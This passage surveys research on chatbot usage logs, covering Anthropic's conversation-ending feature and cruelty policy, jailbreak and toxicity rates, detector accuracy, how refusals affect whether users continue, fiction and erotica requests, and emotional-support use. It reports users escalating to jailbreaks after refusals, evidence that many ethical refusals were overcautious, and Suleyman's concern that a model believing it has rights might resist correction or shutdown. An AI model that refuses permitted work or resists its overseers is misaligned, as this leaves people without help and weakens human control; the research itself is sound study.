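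Anthropic tells Claude to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks. It tells Claude not to do so if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can't add messages to a closed conversation but can start a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. A reporter for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* tried to provoke Claude into ending a conversation, but it kept chatting.

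### The rule against cruelty to models

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a rule for users as well. Its new *Usage Policy* prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" and takes effect on November 12, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the company means only extreme cases in which someone is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and research on models remain allowed.

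Hardly any of the behaviour in the LMSYS audit would break this rule. Most of the mistreatment that Zeng and colleagues could confirm was unauthorized jailbreaking or erotic chat, which the policy prohibits under separate headings. Most of the rest consisted of single outbursts, which don't count as sustained.

Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that the policy is enforced mainly by closing conversations and doesn't explicitly mention banning users. The rule against abuse contains no penalty, but the policy's introduction allows Anthropic to warn users or to limit, suspend or terminate their access over any suspected violation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that Claude can now close extreme conversations in Claude Code as well as on the main website.

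Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, had objected to the thinking behind such measures a few weeks before the announcement. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) argues that AIs do not feel or suffer. His larger worry is that a very capable system could be impossible to control if it believes it may have rights, and Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. *Anthropic's Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI* (Harkness, 2026) makes a related complaint about the new rule.

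Suleyman's argument about control applies more directly to what Anthropic teaches Claude about itself than to closing conversations, since a company could have software end abusive chats without telling the model anything about consciousness. But Anthropic's case depends on the precaution having little downside, which would no longer be true if it encouraged models to act as though they had interests to defend. Nobody has shown that it does. An experiment could test this by comparing how readily otherwise identical models, trained with and without such teaching, accept correction or shutdown.

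Others complain that Anthropic is vague about its reasons. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) reports that the policy doesn't explicitly cite model welfare. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 15% to 20% probability that it is conscious, and that the researcher Kyle Fish estimated 15% in 2025. The model's figure adds little to Fish's, because a model learns to talk about its own consciousness from human writing on the subject and from its developer's training.

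It is also hard to distinguish pointless cruelty from a dark story or a researcher's test, and the detectors in the LMSYS audit did this poorly. Claude has an advantage because it can consider the whole conversation, while the patterns and the moderation tool examined one message at a time. But Goa notes that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations. Without those figures and a sample of the closed conversations, outsiders can't estimate how many were really abusive.

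## Attempts to get refused content, and what users do after a refusal

Most of the "mistreatment" that Zeng and colleagues could confirm in LMSYS-Chat-1M consisted of jailbreak attempts and requests for sexual content. People who want sexual content may ask for it openly, while people who try to override a model's rules expect a refusal and want to prevent it. Others send either kind of message to test the model, out of curiosity or for research. A reader can usually tell a plain request from a jailbreak attempt, but a tester's message may be identical to one from someone who wants the answer.

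Zheng and colleagues counted all of these together, recording a jailbreak "attempt" whenever OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a user's message in a conversation and a "success" whenever it flagged a reply. They counted attempts in 22.8% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, compared with 5.0% for GPT-4 and 2.8% for Llama-2-13B-chat. But Vicuna had no safety-related training, so its users had few rules to override. The tool flagged sexual content in 6,279 of Vicuna's 6,721 "successes", which suggests that many people got erotica just by asking for it.

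In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 opening messages to Vicuna for toxicity and for jailbreak attempts, which are deliberate tricks to get toxic content using text that may look harmless. They found that 7.18% of the messages were toxic and 1.78% were jailbreak attempts. They describe jailbreak attempts as a special case of toxic messages, so about three quarters of the toxic messages probably contained no trick.

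Testing is harder to count because the logs don't record motives, but repeated prompts are a clue. Zheng and colleagues found groups of prompts built on the same template, which scripts may have submitted in bulk. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react to refusals, describes one family of templates in the same collection as "safety-stress prompts". A site for comparing models probably attracts many testers, but nobody knows how many.

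### How often moderation tools flag users' messages

Yan and colleagues compare the shares of messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged in three collections.

| Collection | User messages | Assistant messages |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 2024 corpus | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| ShareChat | 2.9% | 3.2% |

The small gap between LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat means little, because using a different detector can change the figures by more than this gap. Yan and colleagues also ran Detoxify, an open classifier, and counted any message that scored above 0.1 as toxic. It flagged 4.1% of ShareChat's user messages and 1.6% of the assistants' replies. The product whose users were flagged most often also changed, from Grok with OpenAI's tool (4.0%) to Claude with Detoxify (5.6%), although ShareChat has few Claude conversations.

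The threshold can matter even more. Kireyev used scores from OpenAI's tool but set the cutoff at just 0.01 to include anything with a hint of risk. In a general sample of WildChat, 39% of opening messages to GPT-4o scored above that cutoff.

WildChat's rate is about twice the others', and a likely reason is the difference in users. WildChat offered free, anonymous access to GPT-4, which probably appealed to people who didn't want a sensitive request linked to their name. ShareChat contains conversations that users shared through public links, and few people would share a request that embarrasses them. LMSYS-Chat-1M was also free and anonymous, but most of its visitors talked to weaker models.

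People also choose models based on what they will answer. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) estimated users' choices from votes on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. They found that lower-quality open models can compete for risky prompts because proprietary models have stricter policies. A low rate of flagged messages on one product may therefore mean that its users take risky requests elsewhere.

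The rate is almost meaningless in the open version of WildChat-4.8M because Ai2 removed the toxic conversations. These made up about a third of the total, far more than 6.05%, partly because Ai2 removed a whole conversation if even one message was toxic. Later traffic also seems to have been riskier. In the general sample, 82% of opening messages to GPT-4.1-mini, which was available to WildChat's users from April 2025, exceeded Kireyev's low cutoff.

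Ai2 keeps the flagged conversations in a gated version, which researchers must ask to use. Researchers can also use *sharetrawl*, which extends ShareChat and keeps toxic output. It contains 244,484 publicly shared conversations from nine services. In its September 2026 version, 31% of the links came from ShareChat's list.

Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of Claude conversations from the May 2026 data for policy violations, which provides a rough limit on how common attempts to get refused content are in ordinary use of a commercial product. The figure covers all kinds of violations, but only those Anthropic detected.

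### Why ordinary toxicity detectors miss requests

Developers trained most early toxicity detectors on social media posts, where people usually express hostility directly. But requests to a chatbot can be harmful without containing any rude words. Lin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a ranking of races by IQ and adds "Thanks!"

Four researchers labelled the ToxicChat messages. To save time, they skipped the messages that Perspective, an automatic detector, scored as least toxic and counted them as non-toxic. In a trial with 720 messages, this method would have missed one of the 48 toxic ones. They then tested several detectors on half of the collection.

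| Detector | Precision | Recall | Jailbreak attempts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Perspective, at its usual threshold | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| Model trained on the other half of ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

With a true rate of 7.18%, OpenAI's tool would have flagged 7.18% × 0.117 / 0.843 = 1.0% of messages. By the same calculation, HateBERT would have flagged 88%. The model trained on chat messages did much better, so the main problem was the training data rather than the difficulty of the task. However, that model was tested on messages from the same website and month as its training data, and might do worse elsewhere.

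These results are from 2023, and OpenAI has since changed its tool. Zheng and colleagues tested an update from August 2023 mainly on toxic messages that the previous version had missed. The update scored 0.36 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, while GPT-4 scored 0.71. The ToxicChat figures can't be used to correct the rates for WildChat or ShareChat, because the versions, the messages and the definitions of toxicity all differ. But they show that a low rate can come from a detector that misses most cases.

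### How chance refusals allow a comparison

Kireyev measures how refusals affect users by using randomness already in the logs. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so a model may refuse a request in one conversation and grant the same request in another. For example, ten WildChat conversations with one version of GPT-4 Turbo began with the same request for an episode of an imaginary series based on the film *Encanto*. The model refused nine times and complied once. If chance alone decides who gets a refusal, then refusals cause any consistent difference in what users do next. A company could also measure this by refusing at random, but it would then have to answer some risky requests that it would normally refuse.

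Kireyev applied this idea to 354,127 English conversations with 15 models, from LMSYS-Chat-1M and the gated version of WildChat. GPT-5.4-mini classified whether the first reply was a refusal, and WildGuard, an open classifier, handled the replies it couldn't classify. Kireyev then measured whether the user sent another message in the same conversation. He converted each opening message into an embedding, added its moderation score, and kept only messages with scores above 0.01.

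One way to compare these conversations is to pair near-identical prompts. The main method instead uses every conversation and makes two predictions about each: *m*, the chance that the user would continue after an answer, and *e*, the chance that the model would refuse. If *Y* is 1 when the user continued and 0 otherwise, then:

effect = [sum over refused conversations of (*Y* − *m*) − sum over answered conversations of (*Y* − *m*) × *e* / (1 − *e*)] ÷ number of refused conversations

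The first sum compares what people did after a refusal with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second corrects for errors in *m*, giving most weight to answered prompts that the model was likely to refuse. In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, *m* was 0.293 and the user left, which contributes −0.293. The user who got an answer also left, although *m* was 0.371. With *e* at 0.497, this contributes +0.37. Adding up all 36,410 conversations with that model and dividing by the 5,943 refusals gives −0.134, a loss of 13.4 percentage points. (The formula in the paper's main text is the standard one for an average over all prompts. The one above follows its worked example, which reproduces the published result.)

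### What refusals did to continued use

Kireyev tested 19 combinations of model and dataset and considered 13 precise enough for the main results. Some WildChat results come from a general sample and others from a larger sample of risky prompts.

| Model | Data | Would have continued after an answer | Change after a refusal (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | 34% | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
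| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | 27% | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | LMSYS | 30% | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | 31% | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | 18% | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | LMSYS | 30% | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | 10% | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | 15% | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
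| Koala-13B | LMSYS | 11% | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | 3% | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | 1–2% | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13B, base version | LMSYS | 7% | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | 24% | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

The third column isn't in the paper. It shows the approximate share of users who would have continued, calculated from the number of refusal labels that Kireyev reports would have to be wrong to cancel each effect.

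Refusals reduced continued use in the first seven cases by about 3 to 17 percentage points. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, they roughly halved it, from 27% to 14%. A simple comparison of refused and answered conversations would often exaggerate the effect, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue anyway. For Koala-13B, adjustment reduced the gap from 21 points to 3.

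The other six cases show no clear effect, for different reasons. Hardly any of GPT-4.1-mini's users would have continued after an answer, so a refusal could lower the continuation rate by at most a point or two. For GPT-4o-mini in the risky sample, the interval includes a drop of 11 points. The GPT-3.5 Turbo estimate is imprecise, with an interval 28 points wide. Kireyev chose the 13 cases using narrower intervals that treated every conversation as independent, then widened the intervals to account for repeated users or prompts.

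When GPT-4o refused, the drop in the share of users who continued was 2.6 times as large in the general sample as in the risky one. Kireyev takes this as evidence that the effect depends partly on who the users are. Much of the gap arises because a larger share of the general sample would have continued without a refusal. Relative to that share, refusals cut continued use by 42% in the general sample and 29% in the risky one. The apparent decline across the three GPT-4 versions is also uncertain, since their intervals overlap widely.

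### What users send next

Kireyev had a model classify the user's next message in all 3,046 conversations that continued after a refusal and in 2,000 that continued after an answer. The table leaves out empty messages.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rewords or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Jailbreak attempt or other escalation | 19.5% | 6.5% |
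| New topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complaint without another attempt | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, closing or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

In the column for answered requests, a repeated request is usually an ordinary follow-up, such as asking for a shorter version, but in the column for refusals it means the user hasn't accepted the refusal. Nearly four in five users who continued after a refusal retried or escalated, and about one in ten moved on to something else.

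The positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is probably due to persistent users. Some of its users repeatedly submitted the same prompts, and 41% of their messages after a refusal were empty, compared with at most 5.5% for any other model. When Kireyev compared only prompts from different users, the estimate from matched pairs fell from +7.0 to +1.9 points, and its interval included zero.

### Assumptions behind the estimates

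The method assumes that the embedding and the moderation score capture everything that affects both the chance of a refusal and the chance that the user continues. This could fail if a model reacted to a feature of the prompt that the embedding missed, such as a sign of a jailbreak attempt. In six of the 13 cases, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result, but a weaker one could overturn the other seven. Visitors to the LMSYS site could also adjust how random the replies were, and the records don't show who did.

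The method also requires that similar prompts are sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Llama-2-13B-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. The method therefore works worst for the strictest models, whose developers may most want to know the downsides of refusals.

A third assumption is that one conversation doesn't affect another, which is doubtful here. In the three largest WildChat cases, both conversations came from the same internet address in 77% to 84% of the matched pairs. In one pair, a user asked the same question twice within a month, left after the refusal and continued after the answer. If the refusal came first, the user may have left that conversation to try again in a new one. Kireyev suggests that the estimates understate the loss of satisfied users, because many of those who stay are retrying. But the estimates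 may also overstate how many people leave the service, because anyone who opens a new chat counts as having left.

The choice of labels matters most for the smaller effects. With WildGuard as the only judge, the three GPT-4 versions had losses of 13.8, 11.8 and 6.8 points, all still clearly different from zero. Vicuna-13B's loss shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the base version of Llama-13B now showed a loss of 2.4 points. The large losses are therefore fairly robust, but the split into seven cases and six depends on which labels are used.

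The estimates cover only the first reply and the user's next step, in English conversations on two sites popular with enthusiasts and testers. Kireyev warns against applying them to consumer products and presents the method as a way for companies to measure the effect on their own users. Labelling costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

### Refusals in Arena votes

People also penalize refusals when they compare two answers. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena, the part of the LMSYS site where visitors choose the better of two answers. Each vote followed a single prompt. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers separated ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or propriety, from technical ones, which cite limits such as having no access to current prices. The classifier was 88% accurate on a test set.

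| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of comparisons against an ordinary answer, and technical refusals won 13%. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27%. Longer ethical refusals won more often than shorter ones. This agrees with Kireyev's estimates for GPT-4 Turbo, in which short refusals reduced continued use by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, though the intervals overlap. Neither comparison isolates the effect of length, because a model may write longer refusals to some kinds of request than to others.

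In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding an explanation to refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare. Participants were still less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations, answers that the model had made up.

Pasch found that 70% of the prompts refused on ethical grounds had no moderation flag, and suggests that many of these refusals were overcautious. Some were responses to jokes or questions about cheating in video games. But given the ToxicChat results, some unflagged prompts may have been harmful, even though Pasch used a newer version of OpenAI's moderation tool. Voters chose the refusal only slightly more often when the prompt was flagged (11% of the time) than when it wasn't (7%).

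Votes like these can't show whether a refusal was right, because the voter is the person who wanted the content. Someone who asks for help with a fraud will probably vote against a refusal, and the intended victim doesn't get to vote. Whether users stay after a refusal can't show that it was right either. A user who leaves may be a novelist with a harmless scene to write or a fraudster who has given up, and one who stays may be trying to get around the rules.

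People's ethical judgements don't solve this either. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), how a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found its response, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. To judge whether a refusal was right, reviewers would have to consider the request itself, including who was likely to send it, what harm an answer could do, and whether a partial answer would have met the legitimate need.

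## Fiction, role-play and sexual content

Much of the sexual and violent text in chat logs comes from people who want stories. Gupta and colleagues classed 34% of the 573,453 English conversations in the first release of WildChat as fiction, a category that includes scripts, role-play, erotica and fan fiction (stories about characters from existing books, games or shows). They classed 10% of the conversations as sexually explicit.

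### Labelling the conversations

Gupta and colleagues first searched users' prompts for the words "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene", which found 200,334 conversations (35%). But programmers also ask for scripts, and many people who want fiction use none of these words. So the researchers set aside conversations with phrases that suggest other tasks, such as "python" or "cover letter", and had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, check the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation. This took several days, cost almost $1,000 and found 195,271 conversations (34%). The totals are similar mostly by coincidence, because the two sets overlapped by only about half.

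The model's instructions defined fiction as anything "imaginative, speculative, or not grounded in real-world facts". The question "What if Arya was a Lady?", about a character in *Game of Thrones*, counts as fiction, but a request for facts about the series doesn't. A conversation counted as explicit if the user tried to get erotic content, so the 10% includes conversations in which the chatbot refused.

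The three researchers read 300 random conversations to check the labels. In the table, an agreement score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The last column, which isn't in the paper, corrects the labelled share for precision and recall.

| Label | Agreement between readers | Model's precision | Model's recall | Labelled share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
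| Fiction | 0.90 | 97% | 94% | 34% | 35% |
| Fan fiction | 0.82 | 94% | 85% | 17% | 18% |
| Explicit | 0.80 | 84% | 69% | 10% | 12% |

The fiction labels are very good, but the explicit-content labels miss almost a third of the explicit conversations. Even the corrected figure for explicit content is rough, because probably only about 35 of the 300 conversations were explicit.

Within the fiction set, 49% of conversations are fan fiction and 27% are explicit. The set contains 90% of all explicit conversations, so people who wanted sexual content from WildChat mostly wanted it as a story or role-play.

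### One conversation per user

Two percent of the users in the fiction set produced more than 80% of its conversations. To count users, Gupta and colleagues merged IP addresses from the same region that had sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users. If these are the users in the fiction set, as they appear to be, the top 2% are about 200 people who averaged more than 750 conversations each, while everyone else averaged fewer than four.

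Fiction made up 34% of all conversations, but 7.1% when Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user. The first figure shows how much of the chatbot's use is fiction. The second is the chance that a random conversation from a random user is fiction. It is better for describing the users, because a prolific writer counts no more than someone who visited once.

Neither figure is the share of users who have ever asked for fiction. For example, suppose a chatbot has 50 users. One holds 120 conversations, all fiction. Nine hold 10 each, two of which are fiction, and the other 40 hold five each, none of them fiction. Then:

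share of conversations = (120 + 9 × 2) / (120 + 90 + 200) = 34%

share with one conversation per user = (1 × 100% + 9 × 20% + 40 × 0%) / 50 = 5.6%

share of users who ever asked for fiction = 10 / 50 = 20%

Gupta and colleagues don't report the last figure, which a company would need to know how many customers a ban on fiction would affect. Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of users in the full collection had a single conversation. If the first release is similar, the 7.1% also mostly describes people who barely used the site.

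Heavy users also distort the ranking of fictional worlds. *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, a 2017 video game, accounts for 11.5% of the fiction set, more than four times as much as any other fictional world. When only one conversation per user is counted, it drops far down the list, and *Game of Thrones* and *Pokémon* move to the top with *Naruto* and the game *Freedom Planet*. A developer who used the raw counts to decide which stories a model should know would be following the tastes of a few people.

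*What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, a news summary of OpenAI's study, reports that writing fiction accounts for 1.4% of ChatGPT use and games and role-play for another 0.4%. Together these are about a quarter of the lower WildChat figure. Part of the gap may come from OpenAI's categories, since a request to revise a pasted-in story could count as editing, which accounts for 10.6% of use.

### Many versions of one story

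The most prolific user in the fiction set started nearly the same *Doki Doki* scene thousands of times over several months. The prompts often broke off partway through a line of dialogue, which led the model to finish the line and continue the scene. After sending the same prompt in many new conversations, this user would usually add part of one of the model's replies to the prompt and start again from that point. Gupta and colleagues compare this to players who restart a game until they get the opening they want.

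Researchers call users who keep requesting the same story "infinite story demanders". "Story cyclers" also repeat themselves but move between stories. One of them held more than 900 conversations in eleven months, switching between time-travel plots, invented news articles and fan fiction about a Korean drama. The actor Matthew Broderick appears in over 200 of those conversations. A typical time-travel prompt from this user was 182 words long and specified the characters' names, their jobs, a school and the purchase of a scarf, but left all the dialogue to the model. The median opening prompt in the fiction set is 103 words long, which suggests that many users put real work into their requests.

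Gupta and colleagues measured repetition by grouping each user's near-identical opening prompts:

repetition rate = 1 − (number of groups ÷ number of fiction conversations)

Someone who holds ten conversations based on three prompts has a repetition rate of 70%. The average rate was 42% for users with at least two fiction conversations, 69% for the most active 2% of them, and 85% for the ten most prolific. Some of this increase is arithmetic, because the maximum possible rate rises with the number of conversations, from 50% for two to 99.9% for 1,000. Merging addresses also raises the rates, because they were merged for having similar prompts. If two strangers in one region used the same template, they were counted as one user who repeated it.

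It is unclear why people repeat prompts. Gupta and colleagues think many enjoy seeing the same story turn out differently each time, and they cite Reddit users who call AI stories addictive. But someone who repeats a prompt because they dislike every version leaves much the same record. The researchers also worry about a "solipsistic reader-writer" who directs and reads stories without any contact with another person. They acknowledge that users may share their stories with friends or publish them, which the logs wouldn't show. Interviews would help answer both questions. Until then, developers shouldn't assume that a repeated prompt means the user liked or disliked the last answer.

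### Hostile lines inside a story

When a user asks the assistant for a story in which a villain threatens another character, the threat is part of the story and isn't aimed at the assistant. Likewise, a sexual line in a romance may break the company's rules, but it isn't a sexual remark to the assistant.

Role-play is harder to interpret because the user speaks as one character and the model answers as another. If a user playing a detective writes "You're lying to me", someone who sees only that message can't tell whether the user is questioning a suspect in the story or accusing the assistant of making up a fact.

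In many role-plays, conflict is part of the premise. On Character.AI, people create characters for others to chat with. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the descriptions of 1,468 of the service's most popular English-language characters. It found violence or abuse in 22% and unequal power between the character and the user in 26%. About 8% of the characters belonged to the mafia or another criminal organization. The violence came more often from the character than from the user, but when a user threatens a mafia boss in reply, the threat is part of the role-play.

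Toxicity detectors mostly can't make this distinction. Gupta and colleagues found that Ai2's detectors marked 35% of the fiction conversations in WildChat as toxic, compared with 7% of the rest, and that 71% of all the conversations marked toxic were fiction. Removing the toxic conversations, as Ai2 did for the open version, would lower fiction's share of the English conversations from 34% to 27%.

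Zeng and colleagues didn't count fiction as hostility, but they had a model judge each flagged message without the rest of the conversation, cut to 600 characters. Their estimate of hostility towards the assistant may therefore include some insults between characters in role-plays set up in earlier messages. Fiction also caused errors in the patterns they used to detect the assistant's own behaviour. The patterns for hedging were right only 18.3% of the time and mostly matched text inside stories.

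Ignoring all fiction would cause the opposite error, because some people use role-play to get around a model's rules. A better classifier would read the whole conversation and record separately who is speaking, whom they are addressing, and whether the user is trying to change what the assistant will do.

### Role-play on other services

Researchers have also looked for romantic and sexual content on companion apps, in online forums and on services that give access to many models. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, collected 4,664 chat sessions from 237 American adults who use Character.AI. *Me and My Bot* (2026) examines posts in Reddit communities about AI companions. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied traffic on OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. Anthropic's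 *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) gives the most direct figure for general assistants.

| Source | What it counts | Result | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Romantic or intimate role-play | 68.0% | Donated Character.AI sessions |
| Kieserman and colleagues | An intimate relationship with the user, or a hint of one | 63% of popular characters, 51% of random ones | Character.AI descriptions |
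| Aubakirova and colleagues | Text tagged "Adult" | 15.4% | Role-play tokens on OpenRouter |
| Gupta and colleagues | Attempts to get explicit content | 10% | English WildChat conversations |
| *Me and My Bot* | Sexual content or erotic role-play | Under 8% | Reddit posts about relationships with AI |
| Anthropic | Interactive romantic or sexual role-play | Under 0.1% | Claude conversations |

The Character.AI figures are the best evidence that romance is central to some products. But the donated sessions averaged about 100 messages, and a session counted as romantic if romance occurred anywhere in it. The donors were also a small minority of the 1,131 people surveyed, and they chose to share their chats. Romantic role-play doesn't by itself show that someone is attached to the character.

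Kieserman and colleagues' two percentages differ for much the same reason as the WildChat ones. The random sample shows what people create, and its median character had exchanged 796 messages with users. The popular sample, whose median character had exchanged almost 29 million, is closer to what people spend their time on. Both samples contain only character descriptions, so they show what creators intended rather than what happened in the chats. The definition of intimacy is also broad enough to include a secret crush. In Reddit posts the researchers read, some users complained of too much sexual content, and others complained that filters blocked even cuddling and kissing.

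The low figure for Reddit posts is weak evidence about private chats, because some of the communities ban explicit material and people may not want to describe their sexual role-plays to strangers. Companionship and romance each had about six times as many posts.

Aubakirova and colleagues' best-known result is that role-play accounts for about 52% of the tokens processed by open models, whose weights anyone can download. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which both have a commercial interest in evidence of strong demand for AI. They never saw the conversations. A Google classifier labelled about 0.25% of prompts, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. These prompts came from customers who had agreed to this in exchange for lower prices. A role-play that opens with a long character description and becomes sexual later could easily not be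 tagged "Adult". The researchers also counted everything tagged "Adult" as role-play, whether or not anyone was playing a role. The 15.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how much role-play is sexual.

Counting tokens also gives long conversations far more weight. A program that uses a model through a service like OpenRouter usually resends the whole conversation with every new message. Suppose each message and each reply is 100 tokens long. Fifty separate questions and their answers use 50 × 200 = 10,000 tokens. A role-play with 50 exchanges uses 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 255,000. So role-play could account for half of the tokens but a much smaller share of conversations, and an even smaller share of users.

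Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the use of DeepSeek's models on OpenRouter, while role-play was only a small share of Claude's. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players choose open models because these have fewer content filters. This fits Kireyev and Vitorino's finding that weaker open models can compete for risky prompts. Price probably matters too.

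### Whether company reports leave out erotica

At least one company has reported on erotic content, although Gupta and colleagues complain that company reports don't mention it. Anthropic had published a figure for romantic and sexual role-play a year earlier. In a sample of about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025, it found that 2.9% were "affective", meaning that people sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or role-play for emotional reasons, and that under 0.1% were romantic or sexual role-play.

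But this figure leaves out most of what Gupta and colleagues counted. Anthropic first removed conversations meant to create content, including stories the user didn't take part in, because it regarded Claude as a tool in those cases. It also excluded role-plays with fewer than four user messages. Someone who asked for an erotic story and left would not be counted. According to Anthropic's appendix to the report (2025), it added the first rule after a trial on WildChat turned up many requests for stories, advertisements and other content. The rule makes sense in a study of emotional use, but it means the 0.1% can't be compared with WildChat's 10%.

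The products also differ. Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content and trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, so people who want these have good reason to use other products.

The classifier is also largely untested on this category. Human readers and Claude agreed on the type of conversation in 84.3% of a sample of 100, but if role-play is as rare as Anthropic reports, that sample probably included no role-play.

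Anthropic adds that a few power users don't account for its results, because no category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample. This rules out a handful of people supplying most of the conversations, but not a larger group of heavy users. If a company samples one conversation in 1,000, someone who has 100 role-play conversations will usually appear once or not at all. A few percent of users could therefore account for most of the role-play while the sample still averaged close to one conversation per user.

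The complaint fits OpenAI's study of ChatGPT better, because that study has no topic for sexual content and counts erotic stories with other fiction. There is no evidence that either company concealed a figure it had. But none of these reports shows how often people ask for written erotica, the main form of sexual content in WildChat. Either company could find out by applying Gupta and colleagues' labels to a random sample, before removing conversations that break its policies, and publishing the share of conversations and the share of users that involve such requests.

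## Emotional support, attachment and dependence

People turn to assistants for advice, such as whether to take a new job, for comfort after an awful day, and for companionship, as when someone comes back every evening mainly to talk. None of these is harmful in itself. Dependence becomes harmful when a person can't cope without the assistant, or when they neglect friends, duties or their own judgement because of it. Logs record requests for advice, comfort and company fairly directly, but they rarely show what a person neglects outside the chat.

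People can also have several of these motives in one conversation. According to the appendix to Anthropic's 2025 study of support, advice and companionship, most conversations in every category except sexual role-play also counted as personal advice. In a single chat, a person with trouble at work may want tips for handling a colleague, a plan for getting promoted and help with burnout.

### Advice, comfort and company in Claude conversations

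Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as "affective". These were mostly about getting on with other people or about personal growth, which Anthropic calls interpersonal advice and coaching. It counted a conversation as counselling if the user wanted help with painful emotions or personal problems, and as companionship if the user wanted friendship, relief from loneliness or an emotional connection. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, but Anthropic noticed that long conversations that began as coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship.

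To look for gaps in its study's categories, Anthropic had Claude judge whether each of 116,015 conversations mattered emotionally to the user. Of those that did, 86% fell into one of the categories. The rest were often about medical information, dreams or poems, which Anthropic left out because it regards them as requests for information. But someone who asks about a symptom may mainly want reassurance, so the study probably misses some people who were looking for comfort.

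Anthropic compared users' mood at the start and end of conversations with at least six user messages. A small Claude model rated the user's first three and last three messages on a five-point scale from −1 ("very negative") to +1 ("very positive"). On average, users sounded slightly more positive at the end. The most common result was no change, and large changes in either direction were uncommon.

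This is weak evidence that people felt better. Anthropic points out that they usually begin by describing a problem and then discuss it in calmer language. The model also had to ignore the subject and rate only the feeling the user expressed. Its instructions give "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message, so someone in serious danger could count as having improved. A person could also leave every chat in a better mood while growing more dependent on the assistant. Anthropic did not follow users over time, and it says it has not studied dependence.

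Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, leaving about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

The 6% is about twice the earlier 2.9%, but the two figures measure different things, so they don't show that emotional use doubled in a year. The new definition includes questions about money and health, and it excludes people who want comfort without asking what to do. The new study also gives each user equal weight. Requests for guidance about relationships, the closest match to the earlier study, make up only about 0.7% of the new sample (12% of 6%).

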